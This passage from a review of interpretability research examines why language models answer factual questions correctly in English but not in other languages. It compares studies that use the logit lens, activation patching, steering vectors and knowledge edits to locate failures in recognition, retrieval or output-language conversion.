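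The change of language did not cause all of these failures either. At its English test-set accuracy of 61 per cent, the model would get about 185 of the 477 facts wrong in English. These facts account for roughly 920 of the prompts in the other five languages, so up to 63 per cent of the 1,470 cases could concern facts that the model also gets wrong in English.

Some errors may not involve retrieving the fact. Lu and colleagues mention that the top-ranked token was often nonsense, such as "WHAT". *PolyFact* (2026), which analyses the rankings in OLMo-2 layer by layer, similarly reports that the model's main failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. A model that responds like this may not have identified the task as completing the sentence with a fact.

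### Does the relation reach the last position?

To find where recall fails, Lu and colleagues counted how often the lens ranked an English word for the relation, such as "religion", first at the last position. They accepted synonyms that GPT-4o rated as close enough. At layer 16, a relation word ranked first in 43.30 per cent of English prompts and 32.65 per cent of non-English prompts. The relation appeared at similar layers in both groups, but less often for non-English prompts.

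Object extraction also failed more often for non-English prompts. The correct English answer ranked first at the same layers as for English prompts, but much less often. The attention block at layer 15 often extracted the answer for English prompts, but did so less often for non-English ones.

The relation measure is biased towards English because English prompts already contain the word the researchers are looking for. A Korean prompt contains 종교 instead, and the model could carry this relation to the last position in a form that the lens does not decode as "religion". Recall also doesn't seem to require a visible relation word. The model completed 61 per cent of English prompts correctly, but a relation word was on top at layer 16 in only 43 per cent, so at least 18 per cent must have succeeded without one on top at that layer.

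To test for a causal role, the researchers used activation patching to find the five attention heads that mattered most for English prompts in each relation, then disabled them. Accuracy fell sharply on questions the model had answered correctly in other languages. When the model had answered wrongly and the right English answer had not appeared, disabling the heads barely changed the score of either the model's answer or the right one. The model seems to use its English recall heads when it succeeds in another language, such as Korean, but not when it fails.

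An earlier problem could still explain why the heads are idle. If the early layers have not added "Buddhism" to the hidden state of タイ, the heads have nothing to extract. Strengthening recall without changing what the model knows about the subject is one way to check this.

### Strengthening recall with a vector

Models recall facts better when the prompt starts with a few examples. Lu and colleagues, for instance, listed the main religions of Kazakhstan, Afghanistan, Mexico, Thailand and Japan before asking about South Korea's. Five such examples brought the rates of relation propagation and object extraction in other languages closer to those in English.

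They then tried to capture this effect in a single "recall vector". They ran the model on five-example prompts from the training part of their data, across all relations and languages, and averaged the hidden states at the last position. Averaging should remove most of what is specific to religion or to Korean and leave a general signal to recall a fact. For a new prompt without examples, they added this average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ to the model's hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

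$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + s\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}$$

They tested layers 0 to 5 and values of $s$ from 1 to 5 on separate validation data, and chose layer 3 with $s = 2$. The results on the test set, in per cent, were:

| Language | English answer at layer 21: before | after | Final accuracy: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18 | 42 | 2 | 36 |
| Japanese | 12 | 50 | 6 | 31 |
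| Korean | 19 | 44 | 10 | 29 |
| Spanish | 46 | 66 | 36 | 54 |
| French | 54 | 56 | 46 | 46 |
| English | 56 | 68 | 61 | 72 |

The vector contains nothing specific to Thailand, so it cannot have supplied the missing facts. If the researchers added it only at the last position, where they had taken it from, it could not have changed the subject's hidden state, which must then already have contained enough information for the right answer. After the intervention, disabling the English recall heads lowered performance again, which suggests that the model had started to use them. This is good evidence that some failures arise in retrieval, not in recognition.

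Better guessing, as well as better recall, could explain the gains. A signal that steers the model towards naming a religion also improves its guesses, since there are few common religions to choose from. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* cites evidence that models sometimes answer factual questions by relying on biases in the prompt or on words that often occur together. The vector also improved the next step. In Chinese, the share of correct English answers that the model turned into correct final answers rose from 0 to 59 per cent.

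Accuracy in English rose too, by 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 19 in the other languages, so the gap shrank only from 41 to 33 points. Much of the improvement came from the vector fixing a difficulty with prompts that lack examples, which affected English too, but less than the other languages.

Giving the model five examples still worked better than adding the vector. Lu and colleagues expected this, because the examples contain information about the particular relation and output language that averaging removes. The examples also show the model what kind of answer to give. Yet the vector made the relation word reach the last position more often than the examples did. So relation propagation, at least as the lens measures it, is not enough for a correct answer.

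The researchers repeated their tests on Qwen-2.5-3B, combining the recall vector with a second vector for converting the output language. Accuracy rose in most languages but fell in some, including Dutch and Vietnamese.

### Is a fact stored once or once per language?

Lu and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model can use the same stored facts to answer questions in Korean and English. But a model might store separate copies of a fact that it learned from text in different languages, and it might not retrieve the English copy when asked in Korean.

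Early studies of this question looked for knowledge neurons, which are MLP neurons whose activity is tied to a particular fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that some neurons store facts independently of language and that different neurons can store the same fact. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) notes that earlier work on language-independent neurons covered only English and Chinese, and proposes a method for finding them across more languages.

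Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found a mixture of shared and separate patterns of neuron activity across languages. They studied multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in masked words and was trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. For each fact that the model completed correctly, they compared which neurons were unusually active in each language. When the model had to name where William Pitt the Younger worked, the English and German patterns were similar, and so were the Indonesian and Malay ones, but the two pairs differed from each other.

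The model also completed some facts correctly in languages whose Wikipedia did not contain them. Zhao and colleagues examined these facts and concluded that the model had learned only a fraction of them through transfer from another language.

The accuracy figures show how easily an output problem can be mistaken for missing knowledge. Multilingual BERT completed 16.9 per cent of the facts in Italian and 1.3 per cent in Japanese. On single-token answers, it scored about 15 per cent in both languages, but Japanese had only 126 such answers compared with 1,675 in Italian.

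Similar neuron activity does not prove that two languages use the same stored fact. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, therefore changed facts inside the model and checked which languages the change affected. Suppose that they edit the model's weights so that it answers an English question about Alan Turing's birthplace with "Rome" instead of "London". If it now also says "Rome" in French, the two languages probably share a representation of the fact. If it still says "Londres", they probably don't. The measure of sharing from language $l_1$ to language $l_2$ is

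$$\text{Sharing}(l_1,l_2) = \frac{\text{edits in } l_1 \text{ that also change the answer in } l_2}{\text{edits that succeed in } l_1}$$

Ifergan and colleagues built CLIKE, a dataset of about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and tested models with 7 billion parameters. In each language, they edited 500 facts that the model knew.

Edits made in one language carried over mainly to languages with the same script. In Mistral-7B, 38 per cent of edits carried over within a script on average. The highest average across scripts was 8.4 per cent, in BLOOM-7B. Yet when BLOOM-7B answered a factual question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36 per cent of the time. A model can therefore give the same correct answer in two languages without a shared representation, since it may have learned the fact separately in each language.

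The models also recalled different facts in different languages. On average, four models answered 27.6 per cent of the questions correctly in their best language and 42.5 per cent in at least one of the 13 languages. In principle, a model that could use all its knowledge in its best language would answer about 50 per cent more questions correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because a fact counted as known if any of three phrasings gave the right answer, so the model had 39 chances to guess it across the 13 languages.

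### Why an edit may not spread

An edit can fail to spread to other languages even if they share the original fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines why in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. After a set of English edits to Llama with the editing method AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97 per cent of the facts in English and 90 per cent in German, but only 54 to 59 per cent in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

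These editing methods treat part of an MLP block as a memory. The subject produces a vector called a key, and the block's weight matrix turns the key into another vector, the value, which leads towards the answer. An English edit changes the matrix so that the English key $\mathbf{k}_1$ gives a different value. Let $\mathbf{r}_1$ be the change in that value. With ROME, the simplest method in the study, the Hindi key $\mathbf{k}_2$ for the same subject then receives the change $\alpha\mathbf{r}_1$, where

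$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbf{k}_1^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_2}{\mathbf{k}_1^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_1}$$

The matrix $C$ describes the keys that normally occur in the model. If the Hindi key is the same as the English one, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole change carries over. If $\alpha$ is 0, the edit has no effect on the Hindi question.

Now let $\mathbf{r}_2$ be the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would have produced. Verma and colleagues split it into a part that points along $\mathbf{r}_1$ and a part at right angles to it, so that $\mathbf{r}_2 = \gamma\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{r}_{\perp}$. The difference between the change that Hindi needs and the one it gets is then

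$$\frac{\|\mathbf{r}_2-\alpha\mathbf{r}_1\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|\mathbf{r}_{\perp}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{r}_1\|^2}$$

At layer 20 of Llama, the average values for Hindi were 0.025 for $\alpha$, 0.231 for $\gamma$ and 0.901 for the relative length of $\mathbf{r}_{\perp}$. The two terms are about 0.04 and 0.81, so about 95 per cent of the difference lies in a direction that the English edit does not affect, however strong the edit is. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact did not remove the problem.

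The low $\alpha$ means that the Hindi name produces a different key, which is close to a recognition failure. To see whether this was the main obstacle, Verma and colleagues trained the model to give the same subject more similar hidden states across languages. For Hindi, $\alpha$ rose to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME edits rose only from 49.6 to 50.2 per cent. The success rate improved for Urdu and Chinese and fell for German. Matching the names better was therefore not enough to make edits transfer reliably across languages.

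This evidence does not prove that the model stores separate copies. The editing method finds $\mathbf{r}_1$ by making an English answer more likely and $\mathbf{r}_2$ by making a Hindi answer more likely. The two could point in different directions because the answers are different words, even if the model retrieves a single shared fact. Verma and colleagues also caution that their results do not rule out shared representations, and that the layer they edit may not be where the model stores or retrieves the fact. The same caution applies to Ifergan and colleagues' results.

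### Do larger models keep languages apart?

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) offer a rival explanation for retrieval failures. They argue that models sometimes process a question in a subspace specific to its language, where they cannot access knowledge in the shared space, and that this happens more in larger models. Lu and colleagues could have missed this effect because they tested only models with about 3 billion parameters.

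Lim and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the language of the question with the probability of their English translations. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English translations were more probable. The options in the language of the question were more probable from layer 22 onwards in Gemma 2 27B, and in some intermediate layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B.

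This preference went along with less sharing of knowledge. The researchers measured how often a question that a model answered correctly in other languages was also correct in a given language. They then correlated this with how strongly the model favoured that language over English:

| Model | Reading comprehension | World knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
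| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The relationship was weaker in larger models on two of the three tasks. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in several languages, so they lose less by leaving the shared space. This would explain how a model can become more accurate without becoming much more consistent.

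They also tried to move the hidden states back towards the shared space. For each language, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for English questions and for their translations, then added it at the last position. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy and agreement with English, while subtracting it lowered both. Adding it helped larger models less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B it sometimes increased agreement but lowered accuracy.

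The steering results agree with Lu and colleagues' finding that some failures go away when an intervention pushes the model towards recall in the shared or English-centred space. The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker. The prompt contains the answer options in the language of the question but not their English translations, so a larger model might favour the original options simply because it keeps better track of the prompt. The correlations could also reflect how proficient a model is in each language. Only the world-knowledge questions require much factual recall, since the passage in the reading test contains the answer.

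### Knowledge that the model has but does not reach

If a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it, asking in a different way should sometimes work. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares answers to regional questions in their original language and in English. When a model is wrong in both, it may not know the fact. When it is right in only one, it probably knows the fact but cannot retrieve it in the other language. Models differ in which language works better, even on the same questions, so English does not always have the advantage.

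In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, to answer questions by way of another language. The questions came from CLIKE and a second dataset, ECLeKTic. The facts in ECLeKTic concern subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and the main test is whether a model can answer questions about them in the other 11.

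Translating the question into English, answering it and translating the answer back raised accuracy over direct answering by 12 percentage points on CLIKE and 9 on ECLeKTic. The gains were 16 and 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language itself. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by only 7 and 6 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the language rather than from the extra reasoning.

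The effect was large for some languages. Accuracy on Japanese CLIKE questions was 39 per cent when the model answered directly, 53 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese and 71 per cent when it could choose any language. On ECLeKTic, the model also did slightly better when it chose the language than when it was told to use the article's language (53.1 against 51.0 per cent), so a fact's original language is not always the best one for retrieving it.

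The researchers also tried all 13 languages of CLIKE for each question. At least one attempt was right for 86.9 per cent of questions, compared with 54.8 per cent for direct answers. They warn that this estimate may be too high because several attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck. In their control, with 13 attempts in the language of the question, at least one was right for 76.3 per cent of questions. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore came from repeated attempts, and one third from using other languages.

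These results show that models store facts that they don't give when asked in some languages, but not which step fails. Translating the question changes the subject's name as well as the words for the relation, so some of the gains may come from better recognition of the subject.

Kim and colleagues controlled for more of these possibilities in their two-step questions, such as the one about the capital of Rod Laver's country. They kept a question in a given language only if the model could answer each step separately in that language, in this case that Laver is Australian and that Australia's capital is Canberra. The starting name was always in English. A wrong answer to the combined question was therefore unlikely to come from an unfamiliar name, a missing fact or an inability to write the answer.

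Such failures were common. In Korean, Llama 3.1 70B could answer both steps separately for 7,106 items, but got only 2,467 of the combined questions right. For 519 items, it answered the combined question correctly in English and wrongly in Korean.

Kim and colleagues use the term "bridge routing heads" for the attention heads that carry the intermediate answer ("Australia") to the last position. Of Llama's 5,120 heads, 70 were bridge routing heads that were important in all five languages tested, and Qwen 2.5 72B had 42. Each model also had sets of varying size that mattered mainly for one language, and these sets overlapped very little. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the shared heads with their averages, the right answer became much less likely in every language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had little effect.

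They then doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37 to 52 per cent of the answers in Llama, depending on the language, and 12 to 35 per cent in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10 per cent in Llama and 5 per cent in Qwen.

Some errors in large models therefore arise when the model has to use facts it can already recall in the language of the question. It is less clear how far this applies to one-step questions, such as what Thailand's main religion is, because these heads may matter mostly for passing on an intermediate answer.

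It is also unclear what goes wrong in the heads. Kim and colleagues describe them as under-weighted when the model fails, but the size of their output differed by only about 1 per cent between correct and wrong answers. The heads may instead produce output that points in the wrong direction, and doubling it may help for some other reason. Kim and colleagues leave this open and suggest comparing the direction of the output between correct and wrong answers.

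## Does the failure occur when the answer is put into the output language?

When Llama-2-7B processes the Chinese for "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:", the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model then outputs 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang and colleagues use this example to argue that models often retrieve the right fact but fail to convert it into the output language. They consider this failure the main cause of cross-lingual inconsistency.

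The comparison is between facts that a model gets right in both English and another language and facts that it gets right only in English. The model knows the second group, at least in English, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain its errors in the other language.

### The KLAR questions

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues built KLAR, the dataset that Liu and colleagues later used to test entity alignment. They took the facts from an earlier dataset by Qi and colleagues, in which the answer often comes in the middle of the sentence, and turned every prompt into a question followed by "The answer is:". They also dropped relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another, and relations with fewer than 30 facts. This left 2,619 facts across 20 relations, in 17 languages. There are 602 facts about official languages and 336 about capitals, but only 35 about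 places of birth.

GPT-3.5 wrote the English prompts and translated them into the other 16 languages. The researchers reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and checked the rest with back-translation. Manev still found wrong answers in the key, translation errors and missing languages when he inspected KLAR by hand. A translation error usually affects only one language, so it can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

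Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. Llama-2 answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 54 per cent in Chinese, and the overlap of correct answers was 0.62. These figures imply that it was right in both languages on about 52 per cent of the facts, only in Chinese on 2 per cent, and only in English on 30 per cent, which are the failures that need explaining.

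### Separating the relation from the answer

To find out what the model is working on at each layer, Wang and colleagues compared the last token's hidden state for an English question with the one for a question in another language. They used three kinds of pair:

| English question | Question in the other language | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Capital of Canada | Relation and object |
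| Capital of Canada | Capital of Spain | Relation |
| Capital of Canada | Official language of Spain | Neither |

Around layer 9 in both models, the cosine similarity fell for pairs that shared neither relation nor object, while the other two kinds stayed close together. From this point, the hidden state reflects which relation the question is about. The similarity for pairs with the same relation but different objects began to fall at layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, as the hidden state began to reflect the object too. For pairs about the same fact, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the middle layers and stayed high until layer 28 in Llama-2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, then dropped.

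Pairs about different facts are a useful control because all the prompts end in a colon, which can make the early hidden states similar even when the questions are unrelated.

The logit lens gave the same boundaries. When the models answered correctly, the English and target-language forms of the answer both rose in the ranking from layer 12 in Llama-2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. From layer 28 in Llama-2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English form fell while the target-language form kept rising. Conversion into the target language therefore takes up roughly the last four of Llama-2's 32 layers and the last five of BLOOM's 24. The English ranks are a less reliable guide in BLOOM because its middle layers contain a mixture of languages.

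### How a wrong answer overtakes the right one

When the models answered incorrectly, the right answer still rose in the middle layers, much as it did when they answered correctly. The wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers. Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama-2 ended with "La Haya" (The Hague) ahead of "Ámsterdam". Asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, it ended with Berlin ahead of Bonn. In examples like these, the right answer in English often ranked first before conversion into the output language. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but when Lu and colleagues classified Llama-3.2-3B's errors, about one in five fit this pattern.

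*PolyFact* shows two similar examples from OLMo-2. In the later layers, the English form of the right answer ranks high while the target-language form stays low. After further training that rewarded consistent answers, the target-language form rose earlier and overtook the English one.

Instead of "Ottawa", Llama-2 produced a well-formed Chinese name for a different city. If it had simply failed to translate "Ottawa", we would expect a misspelled name or the English word, so its errors are not ordinary mistranslations. Toronto, The Hague and Berlin are also plausible wrong answers in any language.

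The late layers may favour 多伦多 (Toronto) because it is more common in Chinese text than 渥太华 (Ottawa), in which case conversion causes the error. Alternatively, "Toronto" may already have been a close second in the middle layers, because the model retrieved "Ottawa" less strongly than it would have for an English question. Conversion would then only expose a weakness in retrieval.

Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the target language, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ranks also don't show how large a lead is. It would help to compare the scores of "Ottawa" and "Toronto" at, say, layer 25 for the Chinese and English questions. If the lead of "Ottawa" were much smaller for the Chinese question, that would mean the failure began before the answer was converted into Chinese.

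### A shortcut past the final layers

If the final layers introduce the errors, bypassing them should give better answers. Wang and colleagues replaced these layers with a linear function that estimates the final hidden state from the one at layer $n$:

$$f(\mathbf{h}_n) = W\mathbf{h}_n + \mathbf{b} \approx \mathbf{h}_N$$

They made one such shortcut for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts per relation. For each fact, they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in $\mathbf{h}_n$ would change the final hidden state. They averaged these matrices to get $W$, averaged what the matrices left unexplained to get $\mathbf{b}$, and multiplied $W$ by $\beta$ because such estimates tend to be too small.

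An example with a single number shows what the averaging does. If the final layers turn $h$ into $h^2$ and the two examples are $h = 2$ and $h = 4$, the slopes are 4 and 8 and the matching constants are −4 and −16, so the averages give $f(h) = 6h - 10$. For $h = 3$, the shortcut returns 8 instead of 9 because averaging keeps the general trend but loses some detail.

This loss makes the test informative. The shortcut treats every question in a language alike, so it cannot adjust specifically for Canada. If it produces 渥太华 where the full model produces 多伦多, the hidden state at layer $n$ contained enough information for the right answer, and the later layers caused the error.

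The shortcut raised accuracy in every language and for every relation. The table gives the averages in per cent:

| | Llama-2: before | after | BLOOM: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 71.47 | 76.08 | 43.24 | 51.67 |
| English | 81.41 | 85.06 | 46.81 | 58.24 |
| All except English | 70.57 | 75.26 | 42.65 | 50.58 |
| Overlap of correct answers | 70.44 | 75.52 | 54.16 | 60.32 |

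The improvement in English is a problem for Wang and colleagues' interpretation. An English question needs little or no conversion, yet Llama-2 gained 3.7 percentage points in English, compared with an average of 4.7 in the other languages. The gap between English and the rest shrank only from 10.8 to 9.8 points. In BLOOM, English gained more than the other languages, and the gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

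Chinese and Japanese gained the most in Llama-2, at over 7 points each, but they also had more errors to correct. After subtracting any new errors it introduced, the shortcut removed 16 per cent of the errors in Chinese and 20 per cent in English. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from correcting a problem that also occurs in English.

The shortcut may help by making the model better at giving the expected kind of answer. Because it was derived from correct answers only, its constant $\mathbf{b}$ may push hidden states towards typical answers. This would help most when there are few possible answers. BLOOM's accuracy on continents rose from 19 to 56 per cent, and this relation alone accounts for more than a fifth of its average gain.

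The size of the gains is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each language from 21 values to maximize accuracy, and they describe no separate validation data. The chosen values for Llama-2 range from 1 for Vietnamese to 4.75 for Catalan. They also evaluated the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to derive it. The model already gave correct answers for those facts, so including them could not increase the number of corrections, but the shortcut was probably less likely to make those answers wrong than other correct answers.

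### Where the shortcut begins

The shortcut worked best when it started two layers after conversion begins, at layer 30 in Llama-2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. It therefore keeps the first part of conversion and replaces only the rest. Its success in Llama-2 suggests only that the last couple of layers sometimes turn a good answer into a bad one, not that conversion as a whole causes the failure.

The researchers searched starting points from layer 20 onwards in Llama-2, so those before the one they chose must have worked less well. The right answer could still have been present at layer 27. Turning "Ottawa" into 渥太华 may be too complicated for a linear function until the model has partly converted it.

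Wang and colleagues also tried reading the answer directly. They took the top-ranked tokens at the layer where the shortcut starts and translated them into the target language with Google Translate. Only 13.93 per cent of the translations were correct for Llama-2 and 15.68 per cent for BLOOM. This seems to contradict the idea that the model has already found the answer by that layer.

However, the method did badly even in English, where no translation was needed, answering 43.05 per cent of questions correctly compared with 81.41 per cent for the complete model. A top-ranked token may be only a fragment of a name, and at layer 30 that name may already be in Chinese or Japanese. The method's accuracy was 1.67 per cent in Chinese and 0.13 per cent in Japanese.

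The translator also added errors. When the researchers used it to translate whole questions into English and the answers back into the original language, accuracy on Vietnamese questions fell from 73 to 39 per cent, although Llama-2 was good at answering in English. The 13.93 per cent therefore reflects the chosen layer, the use of single tokens and the translator more than whether Llama-2 had found the answer. A fairer test would read complete answers at several layers before conversion and accept the right answer in any language.

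### Can the model translate the answer when asked?

A model might fail to write "budismo" because it does not know the Spanish word, or because it knows the word but does not use it. Lu and colleagues checked this by asking Llama-3.2-3B to translate the English answers from their dataset, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:". The model got 56.1 per cent right, compared with 21.3 per cent when answering the factual questions in the same languages.

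The model can thus translate many of the answers it fails to give. But the comparison overstates how much conversion contributes to the failure, because the 21.3 per cent also reflects questions for which the model never retrieved the fact. A fairer comparison uses only questions for which the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. On the test set, the model converted 39.56 per cent of these into the right final answer, averaged over the five languages. That is still below the 56.1 per cent for translation, although the translation prompts also had the advantage of naming the target language.

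Lu and colleagues then found that, in both tasks, the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27 were the most important for producing the word in the target language. In activation patching, the late MLP blocks recovered 9.82 per cent of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.74 per cent for attention.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a factual question does not fully engage the model's best route for translation, because the activity of these blocks in the two tasks has a cosine similarity of about 0.5. This conclusion would be more convincing with a baseline, such as the similarity between factual questions that the model converts correctly and ones that it does not. Some of the difference may come from the wording and language of the prompts.

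### A vector for translation

The researchers tested their explanation by trying to switch on the translation route. They averaged the last token's hidden state at a given layer over all translation prompts ($\bar{\mathbf{h}}_T$) and over all factual prompts ($\bar{\mathbf{h}}_C$), and added the difference to the hidden state of a new factual question:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_T - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_C)$$

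Layer 21 worked best on the validation data. Adding the vector there made the late neurons behave more as they do in translation, and raised average conversion from 39.56 to 67.74 per cent. The table shows the test results by language, in per cent:

| Language | Conversion: before | after | Final accuracy: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 67 | 2 | 25 |
| Japanese | 34 | 58 | 6 | 19 |
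| Korean | 40 | 69 | 10 | 24 |
| Spanish | 50 | 64 | 36 | 41 |
| French | 72 | 81 | 46 | 47 |
| English | 81 | 76 | 61 | 59 |

This is better evidence for a conversion failure than Wang and colleagues' shortcut. The vector helped most in the three languages with non-Latin scripts and slightly lowered accuracy in English, as one would expect if it repairs conversion. The accuracy gap between English and the other languages fell from 41 to 27 points. Because the vector is the same for every fact and language, it could not have supplied the word for any particular answer.

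Nearly half of the average increase in conversion comes from Chinese, where conversion succeeded on none of 45 prompts before the intervention and 39 of 58 after it. Without Chinese, the average still rises substantially, from 49 to 68 per cent. The initial rate of zero suggests that the model regularly started its Chinese output with something other than the answer, such as punctuation or a filler word. If so, the vector may have fixed the form of the output rather than the choice of word.

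The vector also affected more than conversion. The share of Japanese questions with the right English answer at layer 21 rose from 12 to 24 per cent, and the share of Chinese ones from 18 to 23 per cent. Lu and colleagues noticed that meaningful words such as "mammals" often replaced the nonsense at that layer. They suggest that the vector reduces confusion in the later layers, or makes the model more likely to go through English. Either effect would make it harder to separate retrieving an answer from converting it, much as the recall vector did when it improved conversion.

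### Word translation in 108 language pairs

Bafna, Li and colleagues (*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, 2025) tested conversion in many more languages, using a task that requires almost no retrieval. They gave Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 common words in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu and asked for one-word translations into 36 languages. To translate the Spanish "gata" into Marathi, for example, a model must understand that the word means a cat and then produce the Marathi word. They hypothesize that much of the poor output in less common languages comes from the second step.

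They used the logit lens to read complete words, not just single tokens, from the middle layers. A word counted as solved if any layer before the last one produced a right translation in any language other than the source. When a model had to translate the Spanish word for "slow" into Uzbek, for instance, one layer gave the Vietnamese word "chậm". The share of failures that they attribute to conversion, which they call the translation loss proportion, is

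$$\text{TLP} = \frac{\text{words solved in the middle layers} - \text{words right at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

If a model solves 75 of 100 words in the middle layers and gets 40 right at the end, then 35 of its 60 final errors, or 58 per cent, are on words it had solved in the middle layers.

Conversion accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 per cent of the language pairs for Aya and 78 per cent for Llama. The share was highest for target languages that the models did not officially support. It was 91.1 per cent when Llama translated from Spanish to Marathi. When the source language was Telugu, Aya's failures usually occurred earlier, in interpreting the source word, and conversion accounted for only 17.5 per cent of them on average.

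The method probably overstates the role of conversion. The researchers accepted a translation from any layer in any of 35 languages, or roughly 200 different words per concept, so a middle layer had many chances to be right. For the final answer, they accepted only words in the target language. Their list, compiled with Google Translate, had about ten options per word for German, two for Marathi and one for Amharic, so a correct but unlisted Marathi synonym would have counted as a failure of conversion.

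The two steps, solving and conversion, were not fully independent. Aya solved 32.9 percentage points more of the Spanish words in its middle layers when the target language was English than when it was Amharic. The difference should have been much smaller if the middle layers worked the same way for every target language. Bafna and colleagues take this as a sign that the output language affects what the model does before conversion.

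On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B solved about as many words in the middle layers as the 8-billion-parameter version and got more of them right in its final output. Failed conversion into the output language still accounted for a large share of its failures.

The study's percentages do not carry over to factual questions, which also require retrieval. But the study shows a different kind of conversion failure from Llama-2's. A model that cannot translate "cat" into Marathi may not know the word, whereas Llama-2 wrote a fluent Chinese name for the wrong city.

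### When a fact and a language overlap

A model that knows two facts in English may convert one answer into Dutch correctly and fail with the other. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Concept Search* that this depends on how the model represents the fact and the language. A model has to represent far more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so some features share directions. If the direction for a fact is close to the directions for Dutch, the two may interfere when the model needs both at once.

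The researchers represented each fact by the hidden state $\mathbf{a}$ for its English question, after subtracting the average of similar prompts. They represented each language by $k$ directions $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_k$, all at right angles to each other, that together capture 99 per cent of the variation in hidden states for web text in that language. For a fact and a language, their measure of interference comes down to

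$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}_j)|$$

With only two language directions, a fact with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 to them would score 0.9/3, or 0.3. A fact with cosines of 0.1 and 0.1 would score about 0.07, and the model should recall it more easily in that language.

They tested this on KLAR with Llama-3.2-3B, using facts that the model knew in English. It got 22 per cent of them wrong in Dutch and 71 per cent wrong in Korean, with eight other languages in between. In all ten languages, the model was less likely to answer correctly when a fact had more interference. The correlations were statistically significant but weak, ranging from −0.288 in Dutch to −0.081 in Chinese. Even the Dutch correlation corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in correctness.

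The pattern mostly held in two other models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In each, ranking facts by interference identified errors better than chance in nine of ten languages. The exceptions were Japanese for Llama-2 and Chinese for Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a large amount of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, so that overlap between the English fact and the Chinese directions matters less.

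Results for whole topics, such as capitals or religions, were less consistent. Among the 20 topics, those with more interference had significantly lower accuracy in five of the ten languages. In Vietnamese, topics with more interference tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation was not significant.

This measure has the advantage of not using the translated question, so it cannot directly reflect how hard the subject's name is to recognise in Dutch or Korean. But the evidence is correlational. Facts that the model represents less distinctly might overlap more with every language and also be harder to recall, without the overlap causing the errors.

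It is also unclear whether the interference affects conversion. The layer that best predicted factual recall errors was typically around layer 12 of 28, while Lu and colleagues' earlier work on Llama-3.2-3B placed conversion in layers 22 to 27. At layer 12, the right English answer has usually only begun to rise in the ranking. The overlap could therefore disrupt retrieval, and the damage might become visible only when the model writes the answer. Researchers could test this by reducing the overlap at different layers and checking whether the right English answer becomes stronger before conversion begins.

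## How much of the disagreement belongs to each stage?

Wang and colleagues call conversion into the output language the main point of failure. Lu and colleagues attribute about a fifth of errors to it and the rest to recall, while Liu and colleagues emphasise matching names across languages. These conclusions seem to conflict, but the three teams studied different errors and sorted them in different ways:

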